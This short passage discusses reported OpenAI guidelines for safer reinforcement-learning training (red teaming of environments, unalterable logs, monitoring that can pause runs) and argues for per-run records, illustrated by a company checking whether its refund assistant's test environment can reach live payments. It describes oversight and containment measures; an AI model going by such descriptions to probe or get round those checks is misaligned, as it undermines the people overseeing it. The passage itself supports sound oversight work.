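The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They include review of training data by agents and people, red teaming of the environment and every service a model can reach, records that nobody can alter, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

If developers wrote such a document for every run, researchers would have a record of the practices in use before anyone knew which runs would fail, and could compare the failed runs with the rest. Someone outside the company would need to see the documents for the uneventful runs too. Even developers currently lack that view of one another. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply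 comparable standards.

The mail-order company can keep a small version of this record. Before each test of the refund assistant, an engineer tries to reach the live payment system from the test environment and writes down the result, the permissions in force and the name of the person who can stop the test. After the test, the engineer adds any alarms and how staff responded. The entry takes ten minutes, and the company should make it even when the test goes well.
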